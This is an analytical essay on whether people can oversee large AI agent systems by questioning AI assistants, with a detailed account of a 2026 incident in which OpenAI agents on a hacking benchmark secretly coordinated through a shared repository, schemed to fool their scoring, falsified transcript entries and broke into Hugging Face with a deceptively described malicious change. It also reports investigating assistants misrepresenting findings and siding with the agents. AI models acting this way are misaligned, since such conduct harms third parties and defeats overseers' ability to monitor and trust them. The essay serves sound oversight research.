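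An assistant can pair up transcripts if the stored records link the agents and someone thinks to ask about handovers. Trying every combination is impractical because a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

Madvil and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in a single run, in which an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Only the step-by-step checks caught a badly formed command, and only the checks on the whole run caught the agent's poor searching and the effort it wasted throughout. Madvil and colleagues could combine the two kinds of checks because a model could examine that run as a whole, which it could not do with a large team's records. Manglik and colleagues had no transcript that exceeded their model's memory, and they describe tracking connections across the pieces of a million-token transcript as an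 open problem.

Researchers could extend the method behind Who&When Pro to such questions. They could plant a false note in a large team's shared database, let the agents work, and then ask an assistant which agents relied on the note and what they passed on. None of the benchmarks described here includes such a test, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an assistant would answer.

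## The case against, and the case for a more limited claim

The hopeful argument assumes that the overseer stays alert and knowledgeable however many agents are running. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies design agents in ways that make oversight hard, and that people who rely on AI for long periods lose the skills oversight requires. If so, a person who depends on an assistant could gradually become worse at questioning it.

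### How oversight could wear down the overseer

The person who uses an agent usually also oversees it. They want the job finished, but they have to approve risky steps, judge the results and foresee what might go wrong. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests closely. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own.

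Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people stay in practice by doing routine work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax. An overseer who has received fifty correct answers about passwords has little reason to open the transcript behind the fifty-first. After a year without reading transcripts, they might miss something odd in it even if they did open it.

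Training could make matters worse, because companies train models partly on whether users approve of their output. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training may reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it. Assistants may be more exposed to it than coding agents, since a company can test an agent's code by running it but may have only users' ratings for judging an explanation.

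The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite varies in strength. The most relevant study, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), looked at experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Budzyń and colleagues observed signs of lost skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Kosmyna and colleagues measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Drawing on a study by Ding and colleagues of how citations affect trust, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people mistake the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy. This matters for assistants that link to the transcript, because the links protect only overseers who open them.

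None of these studies tested people who question an assistant about other agents' records. The doctors and essay writers had AI help with the task itself, which may dull a skill in a way that asking questions does not. Some of the reports of failing attention come from personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who stops asking has probably stopped reviewing. By that measure, an overseer who keeps asking an assistant good questions is still reviewing.

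### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 7,230 words of messages to answer one simple geography question, but an assistant could condense these in seconds. A case from the biology laboratory they studied poses a harder problem for the hopeful view. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed, then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, and the result passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

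An overseer who asked whether the result was within the accepted range would have got a truthful yes. To find the mistake, someone had to know the laboratory's method and think to ask whether the agent had followed it. Mitchell and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to fade when people stop doing the work. The overseer would still be formally responsible. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who can more easily be blamed for the harm than prevent it.

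### Redesigning the job

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep oversight, and they propose six kinds of remedy, some for agent developers and some for the organisations that use agents. The last column of the table applies each remedy to an overseer who has an assistant.

| Remedy | Example from Mitchell and colleagues | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own view before they see the AI's | The overseer guesses why a job failed, then asks |
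| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | Agents present related actions as one batch | The assistant groups all uses of one password |
| Monitoring of the overseer | Managers plant known errors to see who catches them | Some answers cite a passage that does not support them |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | The overseer reads one full transcript a week |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Two people question the assistant in turn |
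| Role design | Overseers gain nothing from approving | Someone outside the project asks the questions |

Airports already plant errors this way, adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The method measures attention directly, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

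They partly accept that better tools would help, but a person needs judgement to use an explanation, and no interface can fix a shift that is too long. They are less convincing on alignment, where they reply that perfect agents are unrealistic and that training on the approval of worn-out users would reward the wrong behaviour. An assistant that tried to do what the overseer wanted might help the overseer stay alert, even if a reassuring answer would be more pleasing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies can produce such an assistant by training it on people's approval.

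### A limit on the number of agents

Davenport, who would ban large swarms, is more worried about the number of agents than about people's skills. He thinks that beyond roughly ten agents, not even a group of people could keep track of everything, so hiring more overseers would not help. In an earlier post, *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, he wanted companies to teach people to question and repair the processes that agents run, but was unsure how. Meanwhile, developers have been running larger teams of agents, and RedMonk (2026) describes the cost of tokens as the main limit on team size.

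To argue for a ban on large swarms, Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom in treating ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing a shared system. DeepMind's researchers hope that agents will monitor one another, but admit that they have not solved the problem of how. Davenport would rather have people do the monitoring, but does not discuss the possibility that they could do it through an assistant.

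A legal limit might also fail to prevent swarms. By Davenport's own account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work individually but found a way to communicate. A company could therefore keep every job below ten agents and still end up with an unplanned swarm. But a limit that people obey doesn't depend on an overseer's attention or an assistant's honesty.

### What questioning can establish

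A more limited claim fits the test results for transcript tools better than either extreme. The claim is that people can establish some facts about an agent system by questioning its records, but knowing those facts does not necessarily mean they understand the system.

This method works well for estimating how common a behaviour is. Suppose an assistant reads the transcripts of 1,000 agents and flags 46 for using a password that nobody had given them. In earlier tests on labelled transcripts, the assistant caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. If *x* agents really did this, the expected number of flags is 0.9*x* + 0.02(1,000 − *x*). Setting this equal to 46 gives an estimate of about 30 agents, which the overseer can reach without knowing which flags are wrong.

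The estimate is sensitive to the assistant's errors when a behaviour is rare. If the assistant actually flagged 3% of harmless cases, the answer would be about 18 agents instead of 30. For something half the agents did, the same error would change the estimate by only about 1%. No such calculation can support the statement "I understand what my agents did last night", because that statement doesn't specify a behaviour to count.

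On this view, an overseer needs more than answers before taking responsibility. One option is to require AIs to bring important decisions to a person. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk by Schulman (2023), proposed this well before companies ran teams of a thousand agents. Schulman assumed that AIs would do broadly what people intended, but worried that companies run by AI would move so fast that people would lose control anyway. His proposal requires an AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone. The person has to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits, not just click "OK", so the AI may need to teach them the background and even give them a quiz.

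Under the proposal, the overseer would not have to think of the right question, at least for the decisions it covers, and would need to understand only one decision at a time instead of a whole system. But the AI requesting approval would also teach the lesson and write the quiz, so the overseer could pass after a slanted lesson. A separate assistant could reduce this risk by writing the quiz from the records. The proposal would still miss harm that builds up from many small actions, none of which needs approval.

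Approvals would also take a lot of time. If each took ten minutes, one person could handle 48 in an eight-hour day. A thousand agents that each asked once a day would need 21 full-time overseers. Schulman expected strong pressure to drop the rule because it slows things down, but he thought the bigger danger was that regulators might come under pressure to stop AIs from doing work they should be allowed to do.

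Mollick proposes a "facilitator agent" that decides when the other agents should involve people, whether for approval, for expertise, for a wider range of ideas or because a decision is interesting. Giving people interesting decisions partly answers the worry about fading skills, since people who handle only approvals and failures stop developing judgement. However, the facilitator has to recognise the right moment to involve them. In a small experiment Mollick ran, an agent unexpectedly emailed a colleague, using email permission he had given it earlier. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* also calls for AI that can determine when to act alone and when to invite oversight, and describes this as a technical challenge.

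### What evidence would change their minds

One experiment could test all of these positions. Researchers would plant problems in the records of agent systems ranging from eight agents to a thousand, and tell overseers to look for some of the problems but not others. The overseers would work with an assistant. After six months of daily use, the researchers would test them again, both with and without it.

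If the overseers often missed the problems nobody had mentioned, the hopeful view would be hard to defend. Greenblatt could still defend part of it, because his argument requires only that people ask about threats to their own power. If the overseers did as well after six months as at the start, Mitchell and colleagues would have to reconsider their claim that oversight degrades the overseer, though not necessarily their criticism of how companies design agents. If overseers caught as large a share of the problems among a thousand agents as among eight, Davenport would have little reason to keep a limit of ten.

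The limited claim would be too weak if overseers could also explain why the system behaved as it did and predict what it would do next. It would be too strong if an assistant's counts were badly wrong on records unlike the ones people used to validate the assistant.

### Where the three positions part

The hopeful, sceptical and limited positions differ on seven points:

- **What counts as understanding.** True answers on request may be enough for the leaders in Greenblatt's argument. Steinhardt wants the person to be able to answer probing questions and be surprised less often. Passi and Singh want them to be able to tell a sound method from a lucky shortcut.
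- **Whether people know what to ask.** Optimists expect follow-up questions, or the assistant itself, to lead people to what matters. Sceptics reply that good questions come from knowledge of the work, which people may lose.
- **Whether the records contain the answer.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that adapt to one another can drift away from the facts in their shared vocabulary and conventions. There may be no first mistake for an assistant to find, even in complete records.
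- **Whether answers are slanted.** The hopeful case relies on an honest assistant, while Mitchell and colleagues fear that training on users' approval favours reassuring ones.
- **Whether assistants share the agents' errors.** Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, reports that AI analysts sometimes took the side of the agents they were investigating. Optimists hope that specialised training will prevent this.
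- **What it costs to check the answers.** Steinhardt expects many findings to be easy to verify, but even easy checks are no use if people stop making them.
- **Whether alerts and interfaces can make up the difference.** Mollick would have agents call on people when needed. Mitchell and colleagues think better tools can help only if organisations also change overseers' hours, training and incentives.

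## What it means to understand a very large system

Suppose 1,000 agents buy supplies for a chain of 600 clinics. Each clinic has its own ordering agent, and the other 400 agents negotiate prices, arrange transport and pay invoices. Orders for gloves normally come to 60,000 boxes a week. The clinics are using as many gloves as ever, but in May orders drop to zero for two weeks, and the supplier withdraws a discount. The overseer asks an assistant what happened. It answers that each ordering agent stopped because its clinic had more gloves than it needed, and it links to all 600 decisions.

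The answer is correct, and the overseer now knows why the orders stopped, but they may still not know whether it will happen again or what would prevent it.

### Being told and understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who understood why the orders stopped could follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They could have concluded from the previous month's events that the orders would stop. They could also reason about a changed case, such as a shortage of syringes.

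*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why it can seem wrong to settle a moral question by taking someone's word for it. One possible reason is that people should try to understand moral matters for themselves. Hills argues that testimony (what others tell us) can pass on knowledge without understanding. In a common example from outside ethics, a parent tells a young child that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child then knows why the house burned down, but can't say how wiring starts a fire or how to prevent another one.

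Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. Other philosophers think testimony can pass on simple kinds of understanding directly. How much someone understands from testimony depends largely on the listener, since an electrician who hears the same sentence about the wiring can probably work out the rest.

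The assistant's answer about the gloves is still testimony, because its 600 links prove that the agents stopped ordering but don't show how the surplus arose. A fuller answer would explain how the agents' ordering rule produced the surplus without any agent making a mistake. Each agent keeps enough gloves in stock or on order to last for the current delivery time plus one week. A clinic uses 100 boxes a week and deliveries normally take a week, so its agent aims for 200 boxes. In April, congestion at a port stretched deliveries to three weeks. Every agent raised its target to 400 and ordered 200 extra boxes, 120,000 in all. When the port cleared, the targets fell back to 200. Every clinic then had two weeks' excess supply, so every agent stopped ordering for two weeks.

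The overseer could accept this longer account as passively as the short one. The assistant could instead give them only the rule and ask what would happen if deliveries took two weeks rather than three. An overseer who works out that each agent would order 100 extra boxes and later pause for a week is starting to acquire the abilities Hills describes. An assistant can therefore teach, as a human tutor does, provided the overseer does some of the reasoning. A simple way to check whether the overseer has learned anything is to give them a new case without the assistant.

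### What documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that people could learn even an ordinary program from its documents. He thought the main product of programming was a "theory" in the programmers' heads. Programmers who have this theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why that part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when needs change. Naur took this idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and it is close to Hills's idea of understanding.

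His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full program, the design documents and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have ruined the design, while ignoring features that the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers then took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

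Naur also describes a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated program, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. The teams running it at individual sites had full documentation and guidance but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

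Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and thinks it is usually better to discard the program and start again. In these terms, a purchasing system that agents organised by themselves would be dead from the start, because no person ever held its theory.

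This conclusion is too strong if an assistant can do what the first group did and identify what is wrong with a proposed change. Naur's argument against this is that seeing how a new demand resembles an old one cannot be reduced to rules. But language models don't need anyone to write such rules down, and coding agents now routinely change programs they did not write. Naur's two cases are better evidence about people than about assistants, though they come from experience rather than experiments. In them, even capable, motivated programmers with good documents missed what mattered. An overseer who only reads an assistant's reports is in a similar position and has less training.

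### Whether a group can understand for its members

If the assistant can hold the theory, perhaps the overseer doesn't need to. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985), supports this reply, though it is not about software. It discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived particles. The physicists and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data. They then split into five groups to go through more than two million pictures, and found 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

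Hardwig thinks we must either accept that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that the group knows it and no single member does. If only the group knows it, a physicist should say "we know" rather than "I know". The overseer of the purchasing system might then say "we know why the orders stopped", where "we" includes the assistant.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists can test one another's arguments and are likely to catch a colleague who is biased or careless. Hardwig points out that someone outside the field can expose only the more obvious frauds by asking questions, and has to rely on other experts to check the rest. An overseer who doesn't know how the agents buy gloves is more like the outsider than the physicist. Hardwig was also troubled by his own conclusion because it threatened individual responsibility. If the chain's managers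 want to know who approved the ordering rule, the answer "we" doesn't tell them which person is responsible.

### Why the feeling of understanding is unreliable

Experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 suggest that people often misjudge how well they understand something, so an overseer may not notice when they don't understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

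Participants also re-rated their understanding as they went along. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that across several studies the ratings dropped sharply each time, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. An overseer may therefore rightly feel sure of how many agents stopped ordering but overestimate their understanding of how the ordering works.

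In a later study, *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) also found no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and stories. But *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports that people overestimated how well they understood the plots of familiar films. Its participants also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers after trying to explain helicopters. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found the same spillover in three preregistered experiments. So a drop in someone's rating may partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a gap they have found in their knowledge of that one thing. This could be useful, since an overseer who struggled to explain the glove orders might become more careful about payments too.

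Two of the causes Keil proposed apply closely to someone using an assistant. People mistake information they can read off an object in front of them for knowledge they already have, and an overseer has the answers and transcripts on screen. People also feel they know how a part works once they learn what it is for. An overseer can easily grasp that "these agents keep the clinics stocked" without learning that a delay in April could stop orders in May.

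Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that AI will make scientists more likely to think they understand something better than they do. They cite experiments in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better after learning only that scientists understood it well. In other studies, people who had searched the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

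Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, add that scientists may come to study mainly the questions AI tools can answer well and believe they have covered everything. An overseer whose assistant is good at counting could likewise ask mainly about things that can be counted and believe nothing was missed. Messeri and Crockett also think more accurate models would not solve the problem, because people can overestimate their own understanding even when every answer is right. Their article is an argument about science, and none of the experiments they cite involved people overseeing agents, but it still gives a good reason not to accept an overseer's confidence as evidence of understanding.

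### Four tests

Ylikoski recommends judging understanding by what people can do. They may be able to control a thing, predict how it will behave, explain it, or say what would have happened if something had been different. These abilities come in degrees, so an overseer can understand how the system buys gloves without understanding how it pays invoices. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that every explanation is incomplete, so a gap alone doesn't prove that someone's understanding is an illusion. He favours tests that an explanation could fail, with methods fixed in advance. Four such tests would suit the overseer of the purchasing system:

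- **Predict what the system will do.** The supplier is about to open a nearer warehouse, which will cut deliveries from a week to half a week. Many people would expect orders to stay the same. In fact each agent's target will fall from 200 boxes to 150, so the system will order 30,000 fewer boxes before returning to normal. The overseer should write down a prediction before the warehouse opens.
- **Explain a past outcome.** When the overseer explains why orders stopped in May, "the clinics had too many gloves" is only a start. A good explanation goes back to the port, and makes clear that 600 agents reacted to the same delay in the same way.
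- **Say what a change would alter.** Suppose the agents used the average delivery time over the past year instead of the latest one. If deliveries took three weeks for four weeks of the year and one week for the rest, the average would be 1.15 weeks. Each agent would order only about 15 extra boxes, and the later pause would last about a day. But during a long delay a clinic would have 215 boxes in stock or on order to cover three weeks' use of 300, so it could run out. An overseer who mentions only the benefit has understood half of the change.
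- **Notice when an account is wrong.** Someone tells the overseer that orders stopped because fewer patients came in May. This sounds reasonable, but a 10% fall in patients would not cut orders to zero at every clinic at once. An overseer who sees this can look at the records of one busy clinic and reject the account.

Someone could pass the prediction test without understanding much. A person who had watched orders drop after two earlier delays could predict the next drop without knowing its cause. Messeri and Crockett describe a similar mistake in science, where researchers treat an accurate predictive model as an explanation. Questions about what would happen after a change are harder to answer this way because past patterns may no longer hold.

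The test of wrong accounts must also include correct ones, or an overseer could pass by rejecting everything. If five of ten accounts are wrong, someone guessing at random has about a 1% chance of judging at least nine correctly.

It also matters whether the overseer can use the assistant during the test. If they need its help to predict, explain and judge changes, then only the two together can do these things. That may be enough for someone who accepts Hardwig's view. But the overseer can't rely on the assistant to notice wrong accounts that it gave itself. For this test they need the records and their own knowledge, or a separate source of advice.

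### Which tests each position requires

Under Greenblatt's argument about leaders, the overseer needs little personal understanding of the system, because a trusted AI could predict what the system will do and how a change would affect it. Under Steinhardt's standard, the overseer must be able to answer probing questions about the system and be surprised by it less often, which involves personally predicting its behavior, explaining it and working out the effects of changes.

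Mitchell and colleagues, like Passi and Singh, would give the most weight to whether an overseer can notice wrong accounts without help. They expect skills to fade, so they would require the overseer to pass the test again after a year of relying on the assistant.

The limited claim doesn't require an overseer to pass any of the tests. An overseer can establish that 600 agents stopped ordering, and count how many had raised their targets in April, without being able to say what either fact implies. Under Schulman's proposal to have people approve important decisions, the overseer would also have to say what a new ordering rule would change, including the risk that clinics run out, before approving it.

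Davenport's limit of roughly ten agents implies that people would fail these tests on anything much larger, but the glove example suggests that the number of agents matters less than how much their behavior varies. One rule governs all 600 agents in that example, so a person who understands the rule can predict what every agent will do. If each agent had developed its own way of ordering and kept adjusting to the others, an overseer might fail the tests with only sixty agents.

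## The investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

The fullest public attempt to understand a large agent system by questioning AI assistants took place in the summer of 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt, who had argued in 2025 that people would avoid losing power by asking AIs for advice, now had to question AIs about the records himself.

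### What the agents did

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't give enough access. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant all the agents to work alone, but some of these noticed that they could leave notes for one another in a software repository that they all used.

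Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours the agents knew how to produce the hidden data for any task. They didn't use it because they believed the scoring software would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days on joint projects to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. About 700 agents joined the attack, and most of them hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

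The agents did not attack to steal the answers. They already had them and had discussed them on the board more than two days earlier. An investigator who looked only at the attack would miss that discussion and might reasonably guess that theft was the motive.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, whether they had worked together and whether they had tried to hide it. The investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their published analysis is 91 pages long. OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day.

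OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

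By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were messages. Semafor compares the text of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. If a novel has 100,000 words, one person would need 33 working years to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that speed, a model could process the same text in a few minutes.

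The investigators gave most of the reading to assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. These assistants often managed helpers, which managed helpers of their own. The investigators were therefore using one hierarchy of agents to understand another, and they mostly saw the information that reached the top of the one they had built.

Much of the work consisted of sweeps, in which the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour. For each section that fitted into its memory, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another assistant then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of others, sometimes had a helper read a whole transcript, and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full collection.

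One sweep for agents that had considered warning a person about what was going on produced ten hits. Some were false alarms, which left between three and six real cases, and the agents didn't warn anyone in any of them. The investigators could check the ten hits, but not everything the model had left unflagged.

The messages were harder to interpret than the transcripts because the board allowed only short strings of text. The first message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", and only the transcript of the agent that posted it shows that the agent had concluded its task was impossible and wanted help. The investigators therefore had assistants trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This let the investigators follow a project across transcripts, which isn't possible when each transcript is examined separately.

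### The missing transcripts

Message tracing also exposed a large gap in the evidence. On the second visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and had an assistant search the transcripts for each message's author.

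Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the assistant traced only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages. About 300 of these were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to an author. Allowing for authors that the search missed, the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

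The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Some agent must have written each message on the board, so if no transcript shows an agent writing it, the transcripts are incomplete. Questions about the 285 transcripts alone would not have exposed the gap so directly, because an assistant could have answered them all correctly and still left the investigators mistaken about what happened.

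OpenAI then used a simpler and broader rule, selecting any ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the main board. It provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time the assistant found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity itself.

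| Visit | Transcripts | State of the investigators' understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, later 285 | The incident was much larger than they had expected, and they could draw no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They knew how agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could follow the joint projects, identify who led them and see how the attack grew out of them |

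Cotra described the change in an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Before the last visit, the investigators knew that the agents had names and told one another to hold, go ahead or stop, but they could not tell whether these orders had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. Cotra said that "everything kind of clicked into place" once they could trace a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out.

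Some of the investigators' earlier beliefs turned out to be wrong. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received a task from it, directly or through other agents. The investigators learned only on the last visit that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed.

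The investigators nearly published a report that warned of missing data but didn't describe the projects that led to the attack. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for a broader set of records, but said they were willing to continue with what they had as long as their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option at first because collecting the rest would take a long time. After the results of the message tracing came in, OpenAI invited them back for the third visit, which allowed them to describe those projects.

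### What the assistants got wrong

Missing records were OpenAI's and the investigators' problem, but the assistants also made mistakes with the records they had. One assistant left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences it had made up. In its documentation for Docent, Transluce warns of the same weakness.

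One agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and made the change look harmless in its description. The assistant that wrote up the episode did not spell out that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, which Wijk and colleagues say made its analysis "substantially misleading". They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

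They asked another assistant to review the episode. It replied that the first assistant might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and the agent might have believed that the code's owner had approved it too. Both assistants ran on the same model, so the second opinion was hardly independent. An overseer who knew the case only from these two accounts would have been reassured.

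The assistants also wrote too much. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages take about 27 hours to read, without checking any claims. The assistants had reduced decades of reading to a few days' worth, but that was still more than the three investigators could absorb while running the investigation. They had no time to make much use of the final reports from three of the twelve sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. They had to learn about the joint projects mainly by tracing messages instead.

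When the investigators asked an assistant to look for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. Better instructions reduced some problems. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports.

The assistants did better on a task whose answers could be tested. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an assistant wrote a program that collected the clock times agents had happened to see and estimated the times in between. The investigators tested the program by hiding known times one at a time and comparing each with its estimate. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off,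 in a stretch with few known times, so the method was still risky for dating any single event.

The investigators had no such test for the agents' motives. An assistant read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and judged that 97 wanted access to the scoring software or information about it, and that 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these judgements in detail. The agents' own messages and reasoning support the general picture, but the exact numbers deserve much less confidence than the estimated times.

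### Whether the assistants could have lied

About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used to study the incident. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since made inaccessible, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun the events with some detail changed.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the assistants' work, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. They also worried that reading thousands of pages about agents colluding might make an assistant more inclined to collude. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators would have struggled to notice if the model had held back the most worrying material, and that their method was "completely not robust to that". Cotra doesn't think this happened, and Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage.

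The writer Robin Sloan imagines, in *Digital pantograph*, a sneaky model that reads all 1.2 million messages and reports that it found nothing wrong. To the person who asked, this report would look exactly like an honest one. The same doubt applies to the assistants' finding that agents very rarely thought about deceiving people.

Sloan also objects that an assistant only answers the questions people give it, while someone who reads the documents comes away with new ones. The investigation partly supports this, since much of the story stayed hidden during the first two visits. But the assistants sometimes found things they hadn't been asked to look for. While searching for attempts to delete messages, they found a channel agents had used to communicate, which they had missed when searching for such channels. The investigators could then ask about it.

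### What the investigators concluded

Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They also say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The AI assistants were unreliable, but people could not have read everything carefully themselves, and without the assistants they would have known very little.

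Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for careless AI output. His main conclusion was that people have no good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and aiming for. Overseeing the agents was not easy even with assistants about as capable as the agents themselves. Each assistant could read only a tiny part of the records, and assistants may themselves struggle to get useful work out of their helpers.

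He does not consider the effort a failure, because he thinks the investigators mapped the overall story and understood fairly well how agents reasoned on several important subjects, such as whether they knew their actions were unwanted. His view is close to the limited claim that questioning can settle particular facts without giving someone a full understanding of the system. His 2025 argument had assumed that people would have AIs they could rely on to do what they wanted. The assistants at OpenAI showed no sign of working against him, but they were wrong or overconfident too often for him to rely on them in that sense.

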